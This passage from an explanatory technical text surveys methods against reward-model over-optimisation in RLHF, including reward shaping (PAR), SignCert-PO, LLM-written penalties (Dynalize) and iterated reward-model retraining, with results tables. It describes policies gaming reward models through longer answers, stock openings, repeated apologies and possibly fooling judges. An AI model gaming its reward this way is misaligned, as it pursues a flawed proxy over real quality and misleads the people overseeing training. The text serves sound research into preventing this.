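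The adapter did not keep the policy close to the reference model. After 180 steps without a KL penalty, the divergence was about six times as large as with the standard penalty. Across all the researchers' runs, win rates rose with divergence, peaked at roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer) and then fell. The researchers recommend early stopping, which would be unnecessary if the adapter prevented over-optimisation.

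### Moving back towards the reference weights

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used scaling on all the weights of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They trained several policies separately, merged them and then moved the merged weights back towards the starting model:

new weights = (1 − η) × starting weights + η × merged weights

Here η plays the same role as s. As it falls from 1 to 0, both the reward and the KL divergence fall. The resulting policies had more reward at a given divergence than the checkpoints of an ordinary training run, so moving the weights back in a straight line towards their starting values worked better than stopping training earlier. However, the reward was the reward model's own score. In the 2022 experiment of Gao and colleagues, penalised policies also had more proxy reward at a given divergence, but no more gold reward. The improvement also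 depends partly on the merging, which requires several full training runs.

Developers can also use the method to choose a starting point for further training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. If each round starts from the latest policy, exploits from earlier rounds may be hard to unlearn, and the policy's answers may have become too uniform for further progress. Starting again from the original model throws away the useful training. As a compromise, interpolation starts the next round partway between the last round's starting point and its final policy.

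Scaling down each round's weight change does not limit the total change. With η = 0.5, each round keeps half of its change, so ten equal changes in the same direction would add up to five full ones. The KL penalty doesn't limit the total either, because each round resets the reference model.

### A simple exploit needs only a small change

A low-rank adapter can't make complicated changes, but many exploits are simple. A rank-1 adapter computes one number from a layer's input and adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to the layer's output. If that number is nearly the same at every token, the adapter can make the end-of-answer token less likely everywhere, which leads the policy to write longer answers.

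Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of ending its answer after each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. An adapter that lowers that chance to 0.5% doubles the average length to 200 tokens. The KL divergence of the whole answer is only about 0.31 nats, so a KL penalty would barely discourage the change.

Scaling the adapter down doesn't selectively remove this exploit either. At s = 0.5, which halves the weight change, the probability of ending the answer is about 0.71% per token and the average length is 141 tokens, so about 41% of the extra length remains. If real improvements shrink by a similar proportion, a lower scale removes nearly as much of the benefit as of the harm.

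## Changing the reward during training when restraint is not enough

A stronger KL penalty, an earlier stop and a smaller weight change all limit how far a policy exploits a reward model's errors, but they leave the errors in place. An ensemble removes only the errors that its members don't share. Developers can instead change the reward, or how training uses it, while the policy is learning. The easiest methods flatten high scores or discount fragile ones, but add no new information about quality. Writing penalties for unwanted behaviour and retraining the reward model do add information, but take more work.

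### Flattening high scores

A learned reward usually has no ceiling, so a policy that already beats the reference model easily can keep gaining by pushing its score higher. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score with

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y_ref)]))

where y_ref is a response from the reference model to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to the reference response, so they call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The first point of lead adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, but raising the lead from 5 points to 6 adds only about 0.004.

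In the three-answer example, the shaped rewards, averaged over reference responses, are 0.43 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.97 for C, the rare bad answer. Shaping reduces C's lead over B from three times B's lead over A to about 1.3 times. With the best β, it raises the true reward from 0.45 to 0.66. But C still has the highest shaped reward, and at β = 0.05 it is again the most likely answer, with a true reward of −0.88.

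Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts and compared PAR with other ways of changing the reward. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results after one training pass through the prompts. The win rates are against the starting policy and are corrected for length.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
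| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed completely. This may be because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. During a second pass of training, the win rate fell with rescaling and with averaged weights but stayed high with PAR.

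The comparison with the raw score probably exaggerates the benefit of shaping, because the table has no run that combines the raw score with a well-chosen β. All these runs used β = 0.005. The slope of PAR's curve is never more than 0.25, so shaping shrinks differences in the original score to at most a quarter of their size, which makes the same KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward. In a separate test without shaping, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

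PAR also helped less with GRPO than with PPO. On a second set of prompts, the win rate of a Llama 8B policy trained with GRPO on raw scores fell from about 68% to 52%. With PAR it still fell, but only to about 62%. A Qwen3 4B policy did slightly better without PAR (84%) than with it (81%). Fu and colleagues suspect that much of PAR's benefit comes from making PPO's value function easier to train, and GRPO has no value function.

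PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which makes the exact moment of stopping less important. The shaped reward levelled off during this period, and the researchers suggest using that as a signal to stop. But the formula makes the reward level off whenever the policy's lead grows large, whether the lead is real or due to error. In their tests, the predicted preference stopped tracking the judged win rate once it rose above about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points.

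The method adds little computation, because one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. The policy now optimises the probability the reward model assigns to its response being better than the reference model's. Making a large scoring error larger therefore gains the policy little, but an error of one or two points still raises its reward.

### Reversing fragile updates

GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, so a reward-model error does particular harm when it puts a bad response above that average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) proposes sign-certified policy optimisation (SignCert-PO), which gives less weight to responses that a small change in the reward model would move to the other side of the average.

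Let h be a response's features and w the weights of the reward model's head. If A is the response's score minus the group average and h̄ is the group's average features, changing the weights by δ changes A by δ · (h − h̄). The smallest change that could reverse the sign of A therefore has length

Δ = |A| / |h − h̄|

For each batch, the method picks a threshold ε such that a set share of the responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, has a Δ below it. It then multiplies each A by

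1 − ε/Δ

Suppose two responses each score 2 points above their group's average. The first response's features lie 4 units from the average, so its Δ is 0.5, and the second's lie 20 units away, so its Δ is 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training treats the first response as 1.2 points above average and the second as 2 points below. The researchers describe this as down-weighting, but it reverses the update for every response with a Δ below ε. The reversal can backfire, because an unusual response that scores slightly below average becomes more likely.

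They tested the method using a gold model to label the comparisons and evaluate the policies. The baselines were a single reward model with a KL penalty, an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a penalty for disagreement, and AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer. Another baseline, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The figures are win rates against reference answers at the end of training.

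| Task and policy | Single model | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
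| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though by only about a point on summaries with the larger Qwen policy. The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on every summary test, contrary to what Eisenstein and colleagues found. The smaller size of the ensemble's reward models doesn't explain this, because an ensemble of three full-sized ones reached only 5.9% with Pythia 1B. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO and ran many of the baselines only once, so the ranking of the other methods is uncertain.

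Much of SignCert-PO's advantage over the single reward model disappears with good early stopping. With Pythia 1B, the ordinary run peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. The gap of about six points between the peaks is good evidence that SignCert-PO does more than early stopping, since the gold model was used to pick the best checkpoint from each run. SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

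The method adds almost no running time and needs neither extra reward models nor the original comparisons. But a large Δ only means that the sign of A is hard to reverse. Because A = w · (h − h̄), Δ equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄. A response passes the test easily if it differs from its group mainly along the direction the head rewards. If the reward model has firmly learned to favour long answers, an answer can pass just by being longer, and a policy could learn to exploit such errors.

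The reward model also remained weak at judging the policy's own responses. Its agreement with the gold model on pairs of these responses fell towards 50% in ordinary training and stayed at about 60% with SignCert-PO. Much higher agreement would require information the reward model doesn't have.

### Writing penalties as bad habits appear

A person who reads a few dozen outputs can often spot a habit that the reward model overrates, such as opening every reply with the same word. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, gave this job to language models in October 2026. Their method, Dynalize, trains the policy on

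reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, is given 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and which of them training is about to reinforce. It looks for habits that the reward model scores highly but that make responses worse, and describes each one so that a judge can recognise it in a single response. A habit can become a penalty only if it appears in responses to at least two prompts and a separate check finds that it doesn't repeat an existing penalty. Each round adds at most one penalty to the list. A smaller language model then checks every response against the whole list, and a penalty is dropped once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

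Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks. In counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from human choices between stories. Separate benchmarks served as the gold reward.

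| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Final | Proxy reward, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6), reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing (0 to 100), reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize's late average is higher than the best checkpoint of ordinary training on both tasks, so early stopping alone could not have matched it. The researchers did not compare Dynalize with an ensemble, a small adapter or a range of KL penalties. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found gains at least as large. The evidence is still limited because the counselling comparison involves only one training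 run per method and 50 simulated patients.

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had identified in its own run. The average was more than four per reply, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. Some habits spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model does not score. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that named the source of the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

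Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the counselling reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from training outputs, each pairing a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty with a response that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model alone again improved and then got worse as its reward score kept rising. Adding Dynalize again gave a higher benchmark score than using the reward model alone. Most of the penalties Dynalize found were new, so removing the known exploits had evidently left others.

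Dynalize needs a judge to read every response, which adds computation throughout training. It also reacts only after a habit has become fairly common. If a habit appears at random in 1% of responses, the chance that a sample of 32 contains it for at least two prompts is only about 4%. The chance rises to about 84% if the habit appears in 10% of responses. An answer as rare as C in the three-answer example would probably go unnoticed until training had made it much more likely.

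The new information comes from the language models' judgements of what makes a response bad, so their mistakes become part of the reward. Five of the 20 counselling penalties target explanations of why a technique works or a symptom matters. An explanation that the patient would have found useful could trigger several of them at 0.5 points each, when the average score is only about 1. A policy could also learn to rephrase a bad habit so that the judge misses it. *EvoRS* (2026) warns that explicit criteria can reveal shortcuts and that fixed criteria can miss what a policy starts doing later. Updating the list of penalties helps to catch new behaviour, but it does not stop the policy from fooling the judge.

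### New comparisons and a retrained reward model

The most direct way to correct a reward model is to have people judge the responses the policy now writes. In the earlier example of an ensemble that kept rewarding length, comparisons between very long answers would show that the extra words add nothing, and a reward model retrained on these comparisons could stop rewarding them.

More comparisons of the original kind may not have the same effect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data, but a different approximation may be better for the responses the policy writes later. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may therefore not lead to the best policy. The paper proposes retraining the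 reward model with importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. When Ono and colleagues tried this on summaries with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 21.0% to 57.6%. Adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%, compared with 60.0% for SignCert-PO alone, so the benefits of the two methods mostly overlapped. Both results with retraining come from a single seed.

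Choosing how often to collect new comparisons requires a compromise. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that collecting them too early wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy produce responses that the reward model scores unreliably. By then the policy's responses may also be so similar that labellers have little to compare.

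*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of this process. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them in place of humans. The researchers then retrained a 70-million-parameter reward model from its original starting point, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very light KL penalty (β = 0.0001). Most settings had eight random seeds.

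The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and the gold reward at a given divergence rose. In the first round, the gold reward dropped below its starting level once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but it takes more compute each round because the dataset keeps growing. Part of the advantage could come from having more data. However, training on only the latest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse at high divergence, so comparing the policy's current responses helped in itself.

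Keeping the old reward models worked less well than keeping the old comparisons. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging the scores of the models from all rounds nor averaging their weights clearly beat using only the newest model. With 160-million-parameter models, using the mean or minimum score gave results close to those from pooling the comparisons by the time training reached the fourth round.

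The starting point of each policy mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the reference model in every round was the most reliable choice because it discarded any exploits the policy had learned, though it also discarded the gains from the previous round. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had new data. Interpolating between rounds gave steady improvement but could not repair the worst runs. A better reward model therefore may not fix a policy that has already over-optimised.

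The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that updating the evaluator alongside the policy mitigates the mismatch between them. The experiments support this in the sense that over-optimisation comes later and does less damage, but they don't show that repeated retraining eventually leaves nothing to exploit.

A reward model can also adapt continuously during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a policy that learned that apologies earned high rewards and kept apologising until training collapsed. The paper proposes a reward model that also uses the policy's hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it processes a response) and adjusts as they change. This may help it detect when the policy has drifted. But training also changes the hidden states, so in principle a policy could learn to produce ones that earn a higher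 reward.

Each round of retraining requires new judgements from human labellers, and the new reward model is still only a proxy for those judgements. Fresh labels correct errors that people can see, but labellers would probably repeat mistakes like approving the simulated robot hand.
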